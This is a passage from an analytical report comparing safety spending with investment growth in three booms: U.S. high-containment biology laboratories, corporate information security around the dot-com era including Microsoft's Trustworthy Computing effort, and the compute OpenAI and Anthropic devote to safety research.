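| 2007 | 6.2 | 1,176 | 10,473 | 14.3 | 27 |
| 2008 | 6.5 | 1,362 | 10,365 | 12.1 | 28 |

Between 2004 and 2008, the number of registered laboratories more than tripled while the CDC's inspection budget fell by 15 percent. The budget per laboratory fell from $34,000 to about $9,000, and the number of laboratories per inspector rose from 17 to 49.

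The per-laboratory figure probably overstates the decline, because the number of people cleared to work with the germs rose by only 24 percent. The inspection budget per cleared person fell by about a third. Its share of biodefence funding fell by only about a sixth, from 0.22 to 0.19 percent, because that funding had stopped growing by 2004. Laboratories are also especially hard to count consistently, since some institutions count a single room as a laboratory and others a whole suite. Full registration became compulsory only in November 2003, so part of the early increase may be existing laboratories registering.

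The Department of Agriculture also inspects laboratories, mainly those that work on animal and plant diseases. Its budget for this grew from $2.5 million in 2005 to $4.2 million in 2008, although it had slightly fewer BSL-3 laboratories on its register by then. Together, the two agencies spent about $16 million in each year, because the other agency's inspection budget shrank even as its number of laboratories grew.

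GAO found no evaluation of how the CDC's smaller budget had affected the quality of its inspections, which could have become more efficient. But by all of these measures, inspection at the CDC fell behind and had not caught up by 2008.

### A total that no agency knew

These figures cover only registered laboratories. A BSL-3 laboratory that works on West Nile virus, for example, doesn't have to register, because the virus isn't a select agent. GAO asked 12 federal agencies whether they knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had. All 12 said no, and none was responsible for finding out. Each agency had built what it thought it needed with the money Congress gave it, and nobody had worked out how many laboratories the country needed or their combined risk. In Britain, by contrast, a new high-containment laboratory had to notify a national regulator and get its consent or a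 licence before starting work.

Some of the accidents GAO studied involved ordinary failures. Texas A&M University did not report workers' exposure to select agents in 2006. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped through a leaking pipe at Pirbright in England. After the CDC's new BSL-4 building lost power, investigators found that construction workers next door had earlier cut an underground cable, which local building codes did not require anyone to check. GAO listed failure to fund maintenance among the causes of such incidents. As at Bhopal, owners had bought protective equipment but had not always paid to maintain it.

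GAO recommended that the White House put a single body in charge of assessing the country's need for high-containment laboratories and the total risk they pose. The president's National Security Staff refused, saying that spending resources on such a body would not serve national security. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) reported that there were still no national standards for building or running these laboratories, and that the number registered had reached 1,495 in 2010.

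The White House science office disputed that either the number of laboratories or the risk had grown. GAO answered that each extra laboratory adds some chance of an accident, however safe it is. If every laboratory had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year, the chance of at least one in a year would be 34 percent with 415 laboratories and 78 percent with 1,495. GAO's argument holds unless new laboratories replaced more dangerous old ones, or much of the apparent growth was only existing laboratories registering. The science office couldn't show either without a full count.

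This lag is hard to blame on competition or the profit motive, since government agencies and universities ran most of the registered laboratories. The cause looks more like the one in aviation, where different people set the investment and the safety budget. The emergency made the lag worse, because agencies could get money for new laboratories quickly and none of them was accountable for the total.

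### Research into laboratory accidents

Biosafety also depends on knowing how accidents happen. In 2014 the White House paused funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives a germ new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. NIH then hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks. Two of its scientists, Ritterson and Casagrande, explain in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017) that they could estimate how much riskier one experiment was than another, but not how likely an accident was, because nobody had collected the data.

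Human error was the largest part of the risk in their analysis. They estimated that a worker was about thirty times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. But they found only one set of human error measurements from biological laboratories, in a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians, so they had to borrow error rates from other industries, mostly aerospace and nuclear power. Much of the biodefence construction money went into better buildings, which therefore do the least to reduce human error, the most common source of accidents.

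Ritterson and Casagrande proposed spending $5 million a year on biosafety research and on tracking accidents, which was about 0.1 percent of the $4.7 billion 2016 budget of NIH's infectious disease institute. They wanted a national system for reporting accidents and near misses without punishment, like the one aviation adopted after a 1974 airliner crash. Another airline had narrowly avoided the same accident weeks earlier and warned only its own pilots.

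This advice comes from a company that assesses biosafety risks and would benefit from more money for biosafety research. But *A Biosafety Agenda to Spur Biotechnology Development and Prevent Accidents*, also from 2017, found that the United States was funding and performing little biosafety research. It recommended more work on organisms designed to die without a nutrient that people have to supply, the idea behind Curtiss's crippled bacteria forty years earlier.

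Ritterson and Casagrande acknowledge that governments, universities and companies commit significant resources to biosafety officers, review committees and training, but nobody has added up the total. There is good evidence of underspending on biosafety research, but without that total it can't show that the safety share as a whole was too low.

### The accidents of 2014

In June 2014 a CDC laboratory that specialised in bioterrorism response sent anthrax samples to colleagues who were not equipped to handle live anthrax. The staff believed they had killed the bacteria, but had not properly tested their method. Dozens of people may have been exposed, though none fell ill. A few weeks later, workers clearing out a storage room on NIH's campus found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, two of which still contained live virus. The CDC then disclosed that another of its laboratories had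 accidentally contaminated a mild flu virus with a deadly strain of bird flu and sent it to the Department of Agriculture.

On 11 July the CDC halted shipments of high-hazard germs while it reviewed its procedures, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*. The pause on gain-of-function funding followed in October. That year GAO told Congress it still could not find a government-wide assessment of how much laboratory capacity the country needed.

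*Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* suggests that a programme of applied biosafety research might have prevented the anthrax accident by testing different ways of killing the bacteria. It cites a 2019 estimate that such a programme could start with $10 million, less than 0.2 percent of a typical year's biodefence funding. In 2023 there was still no such programme and no anonymous reporting system for select agent accidents. Even embarrassing failures at the government's own leading laboratories had not led to the fairly small investment needed to start the programme.

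### Oversight in 2025 and 2026

A small amount of research funding has started to appear. The Center for Health Security's *Addressing Agricultural Biorisk Evidence Base Gaps with Applied Research* offers institutions up to $75,000 each for applied studies of agricultural biosafety in 2026. But biosafety policy is still spread across several agencies, with gaps between them. NTI (2025), a non-profit security organisation, pointed this out when it urged Congress to create a single agency. Accident figures are also unreliable. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* says accidents are probably undercounted, because reporting often isn't compulsory and laboratories that don't report accidents face no penalty.

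The U.S. government has recently focused on forbidding the riskiest research. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was in place. That policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that makes a germ more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as spreading more easily or resisting treatment, if the results could seriously harm society. Research that might have such an effect can get funding only after an independent body reviews it.

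The policy relies heavily on researchers to identify dangerous work. They must declare in writing whether their project could fall under the rules, and the independent body may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations. A scientist who fails to recognise and report dangerous results can lose federal funding for up to five years. Universities with relevant projects must set up review committees of at least five experts, so they will bear much of the cost. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that even some scientists who wanted tighter rules feared that the vague wording would cause confusion. Agencies have until January 2027 to explain how they will apply the policy, and the suspension continues until they have done so and the review system is running.

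NIH is also replacing its 1976 guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes a policy that would cover all biological hazards instead of only recombinant DNA, and would reduce paperwork for low-risk research. That would close an old gap, since a natural germ can be much more dangerous than an engineered one.

However, the July policy only encourages institutions that take no federal money to follow similar procedures, which leaves open a gap that has existed since 1976. The government acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require a new law.

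## Information security in the dot-com boom

US companies' investment in information technology (IT), which includes computers, software and network equipment, almost tripled between 1995 and 2000 after adjusting for prices. It grew by an average of 24 percent a year, according to the San Francisco Fed's *IT Investment* (2005). Venture capitalists put about $8 billion into young American companies in 1995 and more than $100 billion in 2000, much of it into internet companies. Technology shares began to crash in March 2000, and IT investment fell by nearly 11 percent in 2001. In *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*, Doms finds that investment in 1999 and 2000 exceeded what an economic model would predict, and points to excessive optimism among telecoms companies and dot-coms.

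The companies making these investments also decided how much to spend protecting them, unlike the early airlines, which relied on Congress for beacons and controllers. Nobody seems to have collected representative figures on security spending during the boom, so the evidence comes from later surveys, counts of attacks and the history of one very large company.

### The Y2K repairs

Companies did spend heavily during the boom to prevent Y2K failures. Many old programs stored years as two digits and could have failed on 1 January 2000. The Commerce Department estimated in 1999 that the United States would spend about $100 billion on the problem between 1995 and 2001. Most of this was safety spending, though companies that replaced old machines also got faster ones.

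Y2K had a fixed deadline, and a company that ignored it risked its own payroll and billing. Computer attacks had no such deadline, and much of the harm from a company's weak defences could fall on other people, because attackers used its machines to reach theirs.

### The CSI/FBI survey

The best-known figures on security budgets come from the Computer Crime and Security Survey. The Computer Security Institute (CSI), a membership organisation for security staff, ran it with the FBI's San Francisco office from 1996. The survey had no question about security's share of the IT budget until 2004, so it can't show whether that share fell during the boom.

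The *2005 CSI/FBI Computer Crime and Security Survey* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2005) went to 5,000 people, and 700 answered. Forty-eight percent of respondents worked for organisations that spent between 1 and 5 percent of their IT budget on security. Another 11 percent worked for organisations that spent less and 27 percent for organisations that spent more, while the rest didn't know. Taking the middle of each range gives an average of roughly 4.5 percent.

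The answers show no clear trend over the next three years. The proportion of organisations spending 5 percent or less was 59 percent in 2005, 53 percent in 2006, 61 percent in 2007 and 53 percent in 2008. Some of the movement looks like noise. According to Dark Reading's *CSI/FBI*, the proportion spending less than 3 percent rose from 35 to 47 percent in 2006, and Computer Security Institute's *The 12th Annual Computer Crime and Security Survey* (2007) reported 35 percent again a year later. Real budgets rarely change that much and then change back, so it's more likely that different people answered, or that they understood the question differently, since CSI clarified its wording in 2007.

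All the respondents in 2005 were CSI members or had attended its conferences, so they already cared about security, and only 10 to 14 percent of recipients replied. Richardson (2008), in *2008 CSI Computer Crime & Security Survey*, warns that this is not a random sample and that it leaves out organisations that ignore security, and The Register (2004) called the survey "decidedly unscientific". The survey's budget shares are therefore probably too high for American organisations as a whole. Changes from year to year could still be informative if the bias stayed the same, but respondents were anonymous, so nobody could track individual companies.

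The survey's loss estimates are even less stable. The average loss per respondent fell by 61 percent between the 2004 and 2005 editions, to about $204,000. Lower expected losses would justify a smaller budget in the Gordon-Loeb model, but this fall may only reflect a change in who answered, because 639 respondents estimated their losses in 2005, up from 269 the year before. In 2007 the average more than doubled from the previous year, to $350,000.

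Company size also affects spending. In 2005 companies with revenue under $10 million spent $643 per employee on security, while those with revenue over $1 billion spent $247. Gordon and Loeb's team attribute this to fixed costs, which large companies can spread over more people. But companies with revenue between $10 million and $99 million spent only $141, less than the largest companies.

### Counting incidents

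The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a federally funded group at Carnegie Mellon University, counted reported security incidents from 1988 to 2003. The counts rose enormously over that period, which includes the dot-com boom. They need to be compared with the number of machines attackers could reach, which the Internet Domain Survey estimated regularly.

| Year | Incidents reported to CERT/CC | Internet hosts in January, million | Incidents per million hosts |
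| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 | 2,412 | 5.8 | 410 |
| 1998 | 3,734 | 29.7 | 130 |
| 2000 | 21,756 | 72.4 | 300 |
| 2001 | 52,658 | 109.6 | 480 |
| 2002 | 82,094 | 147.3 | 560 |
| 2003 | 137,529 | 171.6 | 800 |

Incidents increased 57-fold between 1995 and 2003, but incidents per machine only doubled, so most of the increase in the total came from the growth of the internet. Incidents per machine fell by about two thirds in the first three years of the boom, then rose sixfold in the next five. This would be consistent with defences falling behind late in the boom and staying behind after the crash.

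The rise in reported incidents could also have several other explanations. A CERT/CC analyst quoted in Datamation's *Steep Rise in Net Viruses, Software Security Flaws* attributed the 2001 increase mainly to greater awareness of what counts as an incident. IT World Canada reported a similar explanation for 2002. If companies hired more security staff, they would notice and report more attacks, so better protection could raise the count. A single incident could also involve one site or thousands, so a worldwide worm could count the same as one break-in.

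CERT/CC stopped publishing its count of reported incidents in 2004 because automated tools had made attacks so common that the count was little use for measuring their scope or impact.

### Microsoft's change of priorities

Microsoft's software ran on most personal computers and many servers, so its security decisions affected almost everyone. Its licences disclaimed most liability for damage from flaws in that software. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* names three attacks that led the company to change course. The "I Love You" worm spread through email in May 2000. Code Red infected more than 350,000 web servers in one day in July 2001, and Nimda followed that September.

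Customers shared some of the responsibility. Nimda exploited a flaw that Microsoft had disclosed 357 days earlier, according to eWeek's *Microsofts Tipping Point*, so many victims had gone almost a year without installing a free fix. But customers were also losing patience with Microsoft. Gartner advised companies hit by both Nimda and Code Red to look immediately for alternatives to Microsoft's web server.

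On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates sent all Microsoft employees a memo titled "Trustworthy computing", which The Register published in full. He made security the company's highest priority and told staff to choose it over new features when the two conflicted. Gates had sent similar memos before, about the importance of the internet and about Microsoft's new software platform. The best known of the internet memos dates from May 1995, almost seven years before the one on security.

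The Register suspected a publicity exercise, pointing out that Microsoft had stopped its email program from automatically launching malicious attachments only after years of public humiliation. In *Results, Not Resolutions* (Schneier on Security, 2002), the security experts Bruce Schneier and Adam Shostack warned that progress is harder to measure in trustworthiness than in performance or features.

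To act on the memo, Microsoft interrupted the work of more than 8,500 engineers for nearly two months so that they could take training and look for flaws in Windows. *Gates says Microsoft security push cost $100 mln* (Abreu, 2002) reports Gates's estimate that this cost at least $100 million. Six months later, a Microsoft vice president said the effort had taken 10 weeks and cost $200 million, according to InternetNews' *Microsoft Promises a More Secure 2003* (2003).

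The higher figure is more believable for the halt itself. A cost of $100 million for two months comes to about $70,000 per year for each of the 8,500 engineers, which seems low for salary, benefits and office space. The later estimate comes to about $120,000. Microsoft spent roughly $4.3 billion on research and development that year, so even $200 million was less than 5 percent of that spending. Neither figure appears to include sales lost to product delays.

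The halt was an emergency measure, but Microsoft then made the work routine. The company's paper *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* describes the process. Before writing code, engineers work out how someone might attack the product. They then check the code with automated tools, feed it malformed data to see whether it fails, and submit it to a final review by people outside the product team. By 2005 Microsoft was making this process compulsory for any software that handled personal data, connected to the internet or was likely to be used in an organisation. It also required engineers to take security training every year.

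Microsoft had set up a central security team well before 2002, and the team grew significantly after the memo. The earlier team may have had too few people or too little authority over product managers, but the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

### Flaws per product

Microsoft issues a security bulletin when it fixes one or more flaws. In a post, one of its security engineers compared the number of bulletins issued before and after the company adopted the new methods.

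| Product | Without the new methods | With the new methods | Period compared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 | 40 | 9 | First 320 days on sale |
| SQL Server 2000 | 13 | 3 | 15 months before and after an update |
| Exchange 2000 | 7 | 1 | 21 months before and after an update |

The Windows row includes only bulletins that Microsoft rated critical or important. Other counts show a smaller improvement. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* gives 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, a fall of 61 percent. In an interview on its own news site, Microsoft claimed 63 percent fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in the first year.

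All these figures come from Microsoft, which benefits from them and had to rate the older Windows bulletins in retrospect. The results for SQL Server and Exchange are also weaker evidence, because people tend to find fewer flaws in a product as it ages. But more people were searching for Windows flaws by 2003 than in 2000, which would make the improvement look smaller than it was. The Windows comparison is decent evidence that the work helped. Part of the gain probably came from the cheap change of shipping Windows Server 2003 with more features switched off, which gave attackers less to attack.

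Customers benefited slowly. MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (2003) predicted that the improved systems would take several years to make up even half of the servers in use. In January 2003 the Slammer worm spread through a flaw in SQL Server that Microsoft had disclosed 184 days earlier. The Blaster worm followed in August, only 26 days after Microsoft disclosed the flaw it used. Windows Server 2003 also had that flaw, despite the new reviews.

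Microsoft's priorities later shifted again. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a 2016 Microsoft signing key, which should have been inactive, to forge credentials and read the email of senior US officials. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the State Department discovered the intrusion because it had paid for extra activity logs. Few, if any, other victims had bought them, and Microsoft could not recover past logs for those who hadn't. Microsoft charged extra for this protection, and its customers bore most of the harm when they lacked it.

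The board, a US government panel, concluded that Microsoft had "drifted away from this ethos" of 2002, GeekWire reported. In November 2025, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) put the company's security effort at the equivalent of 35,000 full-time engineers, equal to about 15 percent of its roughly 228,000 employees. That share is large, but it overstates protective work if it includes people who build the security products Microsoft sells. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), published in July, lists results such as removing public access to more than 732,000 resources, but gives no headcount or cost.

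### Which outside pressures moved budgets?

Three sets of rules put pressure on companies that used computers.

| Rule | Adopted | Started to apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | July 2002 | Audits of internal controls at large companies from November 2004 |
| California's breach notification law | September 2002 | July 2003 |
| Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard | December 2004 | First major deadline in June 2005 |

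All three came after Gates's memo, so they can't explain Microsoft's turn toward security. The worms and the threat of losing customers explain it better.

Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires executives to vouch for the controls behind their financial reports, including those on who can change financial records. In the 2005 CSI/FBI survey, respondents in eight of 14 sectors believed the act was affecting their security work, up from five the year before. Yet security's share of IT budgets barely changed. The act may have increased security and IT spending together, or it may have moved money within security budgets towards audits and paperwork.

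California's law requires companies to tell residents when someone may have stolen their unencrypted personal data. In February 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint notified Californians that criminals posing as customers had obtained their records, and it soon had to notify people in other states. It later agreed to pay $15 million to settle federal charges. Most other states passed similar laws within a few years.

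In theory this law should matter most, because it makes a company bear some of the harm it would otherwise leave to its customers. The survey contains only a hint that it did. The share of organisations using return on investment to assess security spending fell from 55 percent in 2004 to 38 percent in 2005. Gordon and colleagues suggest that publicity about breaches had made security a "must-do" that no longer needed a financial justification. But CSI sent out the survey in January and early February, mostly before the ChoicePoint case became public, so it can't explain much of the drop.

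State governments spent $497 per employee, more than any other sector, and the team wondered whether new state laws were the reason. But state governments had been in the middle of the range a year earlier, and federal agencies fell from near the top to $30 per employee over the same year. Changes that large in one year are probably due more to differences in who replied than to the laws.

The card companies set the payment card standard for small and large shops alike, and they could fine banks and merchants or stop them from accepting cards. Dark Reading suggested that some small companies could not afford the training and software to comply, given how much they were already spending per employee. InternetNews' *Computer Crime And The Bottom Line* reported that respondents to the 2006 survey named regulatory compliance among their most critical security issues. The rules got security managers'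 attention, but there is no good evidence that any single rule raised the overall share before 2008.

### Did the crash raise security's share?

A crash can raise security's share of the IT budget without any extra security spending, because the rest of the budget shrinks. This effect was probably small. Suppose a company spends 3 percent of its IT budget on security and then cuts everything else by 11 percent, the size of the fall in IT investment in 2001. Security's share rises to only 3.4 percent, and a cut of a quarter would raise it to about 4 percent.

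Most IT budgets also pay for staff and maintenance, which are harder to cut than new equipment, so the real effect may have been even smaller. IT investment was growing again by 2004, which would have reversed some of that effect. Avasant's *IT Security Spending Holds Strong and Steady* (November 2005) reported that security budgets had held constant while the cost of cleaning up after malicious software fell. Companies could therefore buy more prevention with no change in security's budget share or total.

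The crash may also have helped by making delays less risky. At the height of the boom, a company that paused development for two months risked losing a market. By 2002, few of Microsoft's rivals had the money to exploit a delay. That would support the racing models, but the worms came at almost the same time, so we can't separate the two causes in this case.

### Security's share since 2005

Figures from companies that sell security products need particular care because fear of attacks helps their sales. Even accurate sales figures are a poor measure of security's share of spending. CSI's 2007 survey cites a Gartner estimate that worldwide security software revenue rose by almost 15 percent in 2005, to $7.4 billion. More than half of that revenue came from anti-virus software, and the total excludes the salaries of security staff, which are a large part of any security budget.

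Statista's *Percentage of total IT budgets spent on IT security* (2018) shows the share rising fairly steadily from 2005 and reaching 10.6 percent in 2017. The figures come from surveys by the Ponemon Institute with Thales, which sells encryption products. Gartner's average for 2016 was only 5.6 percent.

The recent surveys described in the first section differ by about as much. The IANS share fell to 10.9 percent in 2025, while the 2026 benchmark's was 5.8 percent. IANS misses companies too small or too careless to have a security chief, but it is still probably the best recent source for the direction of change because it has asked similar people the same question for several years.

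These figures suggest that security's share has risen from its rough 4.5 percent average in 2005, with estimates of the increase ranging from a quarter to more than a doubling. Most of the increase seems to have come before the late 2010s, since the two higher estimates, for 2017 and 2025, are almost the same, as are the two lower ones, for 2016 and 2026. The share seems to have levelled off since then, and the fall in 2025 gives no reason to think it is still rising.

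## Compute for safety at OpenAI and Anthropic

Compute is one of the largest expenses at frontier labs, and the labs decide for themselves how much of it goes to safety. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fixed amount of compute for safety, and in 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how much it actually uses. These two figures are the most direct public evidence on whether safety spending is keeping pace with capability investment.

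### How fast compute spending is growing

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research group Epoch AI. That quarterly rate is close to $40 billion a year, about 90 times the 2023 total. Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. US investment in information technology grew by 24 percent a year in the dot-com boom, though that figure covers a whole economy rather than a single company.

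OpenAI started from a higher level. It committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget by Epoch AI's estimate.

Anthropic had to publish its accounts when it applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. The previous quarter had shown a profit of $974 million. The third-quarter revenue and loss imply operating costs of about $17.6 billion, more than half of which went to compute. Revenue growth slowed in the same quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). But Anthropic has also committed to buy $895.4 billion of compute, enough to last 22 years at the third-quarter rate, which suggests it plans to keep growing.

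Only part of this compute goes to research. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers, a split of 60 to 40. It calls these estimates somewhat speculative. Two Chinese AI companies, Minimax and Z.ai, published firmer figures when they sold shares in January 2026. Research accounted for 79 percent of Minimax's compute spending and 95 percent of Z.ai's, but both had few customers.

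The split may have changed since then. Gan's figure of at least 73 percent for one frontier lab in 2026 covers all uses except serving paying customers, so it could include serving free users as well as research.

Compute at OpenAI and Anthropic can't grow faster than the world's supply forever. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute, and Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced labs together used less than half. Those labs may hold a much larger share within a few years, and their growth would then depend more on how fast chipmakers can produce chips. If growth slowed, safety's share of compute could recover.

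### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It was led by Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and Jan Leike, who ran the company's alignment research. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years.

OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date", which is a fixed amount, though many people remember the pledge as a fifth of all its compute. The table shows what share of OpenAI's total compute that amount would be if the total tripled every year, starting from 100 units at the time of the pledge.

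| Years after the pledge | Total compute | Pledged compute | Pledge as share of total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 1 | 300 | 20 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 20 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 20 | 0.2% |

OpenAI could have met its commitment even if safety's share of its compute fell by 96 percent in three years, from 20 percent to 0.7 percent. On a $50 billion compute budget in 2026, 0.7 percent would be about $370 million, compared with $10 billion at 20 percent.

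The pledge's wording allows other readings. The table assumes that safety researchers get the same fifth of the 2023 chips each year for four years, or 80 of the 4,000 units of compute that OpenAI would use over the period (2 percent). If OpenAI instead meant a fifth of one year's compute, spread over four years, the total is 20 units, or 0.5 percent. "Secured" could also include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. If those tripled the starting amount, the pledge would equal 2.2 percent of the total after three years instead of 0.7 percent. Under all of these readings, the pledge is far below 20 percent of what OpenAI uses now.

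The team doesn't seem to have received even the fixed amount. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never received close to the amount of compute it was promised.

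Five US senators asked OpenAI that July whether it would honour the pledge. The company replied that it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the whole company, not just one team. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said much the same on social media, but described the commitment as at least 20 percent of "the computing resources", without the words "secured to date".

The Fortune story relied on anonymous sources, and people who have just lost an argument over resources may exaggerate. But Leike complained about compute under his own name, and OpenAI didn't deny in its reply that it had refused the team's requests. OpenAI also made the pledge much easier to meet by applying it to safety work across the company, which could include filtering harmful requests to a chatbot. The 2023 announcement was about controlling superintelligent AI. OpenAI gave no figure for how much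 compute any of this work had received, so outsiders couldn't check either version.

The refusals suggest that incentives limited safety compute more than slow hiring did, since the team already existed and was asking for chips. The chips would have been just as useful for training the next model or serving ChatGPT's customers, and both uses become more valuable in a boom.

### Anthropic's estimate for one week

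On 17 September 2026 Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It covers how much of Anthropic's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents at the company, and how it allocates its compute. Between 13 and 20 July, about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety research.

Anthropic calls this estimate conservative, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The estimate does not count research that improved both safety and capability as safety research, and it leaves out compute for safety classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers.

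The first of these rules excludes work that, like Schumpeter's brakes, improves both safety and capability. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful, so it would count as capability work. Safety's true share could therefore be much higher. If a further 10 percent of research compute went to such mixed work, including it would raise safety's share from 6 percent to 16 percent.

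Excluding classifiers matters more for a measure of protection than for a measure of research. Anthropic also monitors its own AI agents, and in August its systems checked more than a billion of the agents' decisions. Most of this is protection at runtime, which a figure for safety research isn't meant to include.

Press accounts disagree about what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. IT之家 reports it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research, in which AI does much of the work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports it as AI-driven research's share of research compute. IT之家's account is more likely to be right because it is more detailed and appeared within a day of Anthropic's release. If so, safety's share of the remaining research compute must have been below 6 percent. That would make sense if the remaining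 research included large training runs, which use a lot of compute and mostly serve capability.

One week of data can't show whether safety's share of research compute is rising or falling, and that week may not be typical, because big training runs start and stop. Suppose safety research steadily uses 6 units of compute and other research uses 94, including 40 for a training run. If the run ends and its chips go to serving customers, safety's share rises from 6 to 10 percent without any change in safety research.

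Anthropic's AI model, Claude, led about 26 percent of the company's AI research work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. If AI-driven research really is more safety-heavy than the rest, this shift could raise the overall safety share, unless Anthropic uses the new capacity mainly for capability work. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if AI companies agree to slow down. It says a company could use such measurements to, for example, reserve compute for safety or cap the share that AI research agents can use.

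Anthropic's safety compute would have had to grow about as fast as its research compute since 2023, perhaps fourfold a year, to remain a constant share of it. No comparable figure exists for any earlier year, so nobody outside the company can say whether it grew that fast.

### What the 6 percent is worth in dollars

Converting the share into money requires assuming how much of Anthropic's compute goes to research. The table uses an annual rate of $40 billion and three research shares. The middle share is Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, and the highest is Gan's figure, which counts all compute not used to serve paying customers as research.

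| Research as share of all compute | Research compute, $ billion a year | Safety research, $ billion a year | Safety as share of all compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 16.0 | 1.0 | 2.4% |
| 60% | 24.0 | 1.4 | 3.6% |
| 73% | 29.2 | 1.8 | 4.4% |

The middle row comes to about $28 million for the week. This assumes that an hour on a given chip costs the same for every use and that the July week was typical of the quarter. Because spending was growing fourfold a year, the weekly total in mid-July was probably about a tenth below the quarter's average, so the real figure may be nearer $25 million.

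At $1.4 billion a year, Anthropic's spending on compute for safety research would be more than three times what the whole company spent on compute in 2023. Safety spending has therefore almost certainly risen a great deal, whether or not its share has grown.

The same calculation allows a rough comparison with OpenAI. If safety research uses 3.6 percent of all Anthropic's compute, its share is about five times the 0.7 percent that OpenAI's pledge would require in 2026, and about a seventh of the 25 percent minimum that the AI Futures Project gives as an example. Gan's model started from a safety share of about 9 percent of research compute. Anthropic's figure is lower, though the gap could disappear if mixed work counted as safety research.

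### Does safety research need as much compute?

Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so safety's share of compute doesn't directly measure how much effort goes into it. Researchers can test many ideas on small models, and studying a finished model takes far less compute than training it. A company could have a large, well-supported safety staff that uses only a few percent of its compute.

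But this can't fully explain a low share, because OpenAI's team asked for more chips and said the shortage was holding up its research. Compute is also becoming a better measure of research effort, as AI agents that run on it take over work that people used to do. A safety team that can't get enough chips can then run fewer agents as well as fewer experiments.

Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) models AI software progress with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. In the formula, progress is proportional to *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45, where *L* is research labour, from people or AI, and *C* is research compute. The two are multiplied because research needs both ideas and the compute to test them. On this model, doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46 percent and doubling compute alone by 37 percent, while doubling both doubles it.

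Tadepalli uses the formula to question how much of Anthropic's recent acceleration comes from AI doing research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. But a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute, which also speeds up progress. After accounting for the added compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half and concludes that the result supports rules that restrict research compute.

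The formula can also give a rough idea of how a falling safety share affects the relative speed of safety research. Suppose capability compute quadruples in a year, safety compute only doubles, and the number of researchers on each side stays the same. Capability research then goes 1.87 times as fast and safety research 1.37 times as fast. Relative to capability research, safety research has half as much compute as before but is only about a quarter slower. If safety research depends less on compute than capability research does, as Anthropic suggests, the relative slowdown is smaller still. The formula describes software progress in general, though, and safety research may respond to compute quite differently.

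A fall in safety's share of compute probably overstates the fall in safety research. Safety research would still fall, though, unless the company added enough safety staff to compensate.

### What Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI disclose

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't seem to have published any comparable figure for safety's share of their compute. Outsiders also can't be sure how much compute these companies' AI labs have. Google's parent company and Meta report how much they invest in data centres, but those data centres also run search, advertising and social networks, and Google rents out many of its chips.

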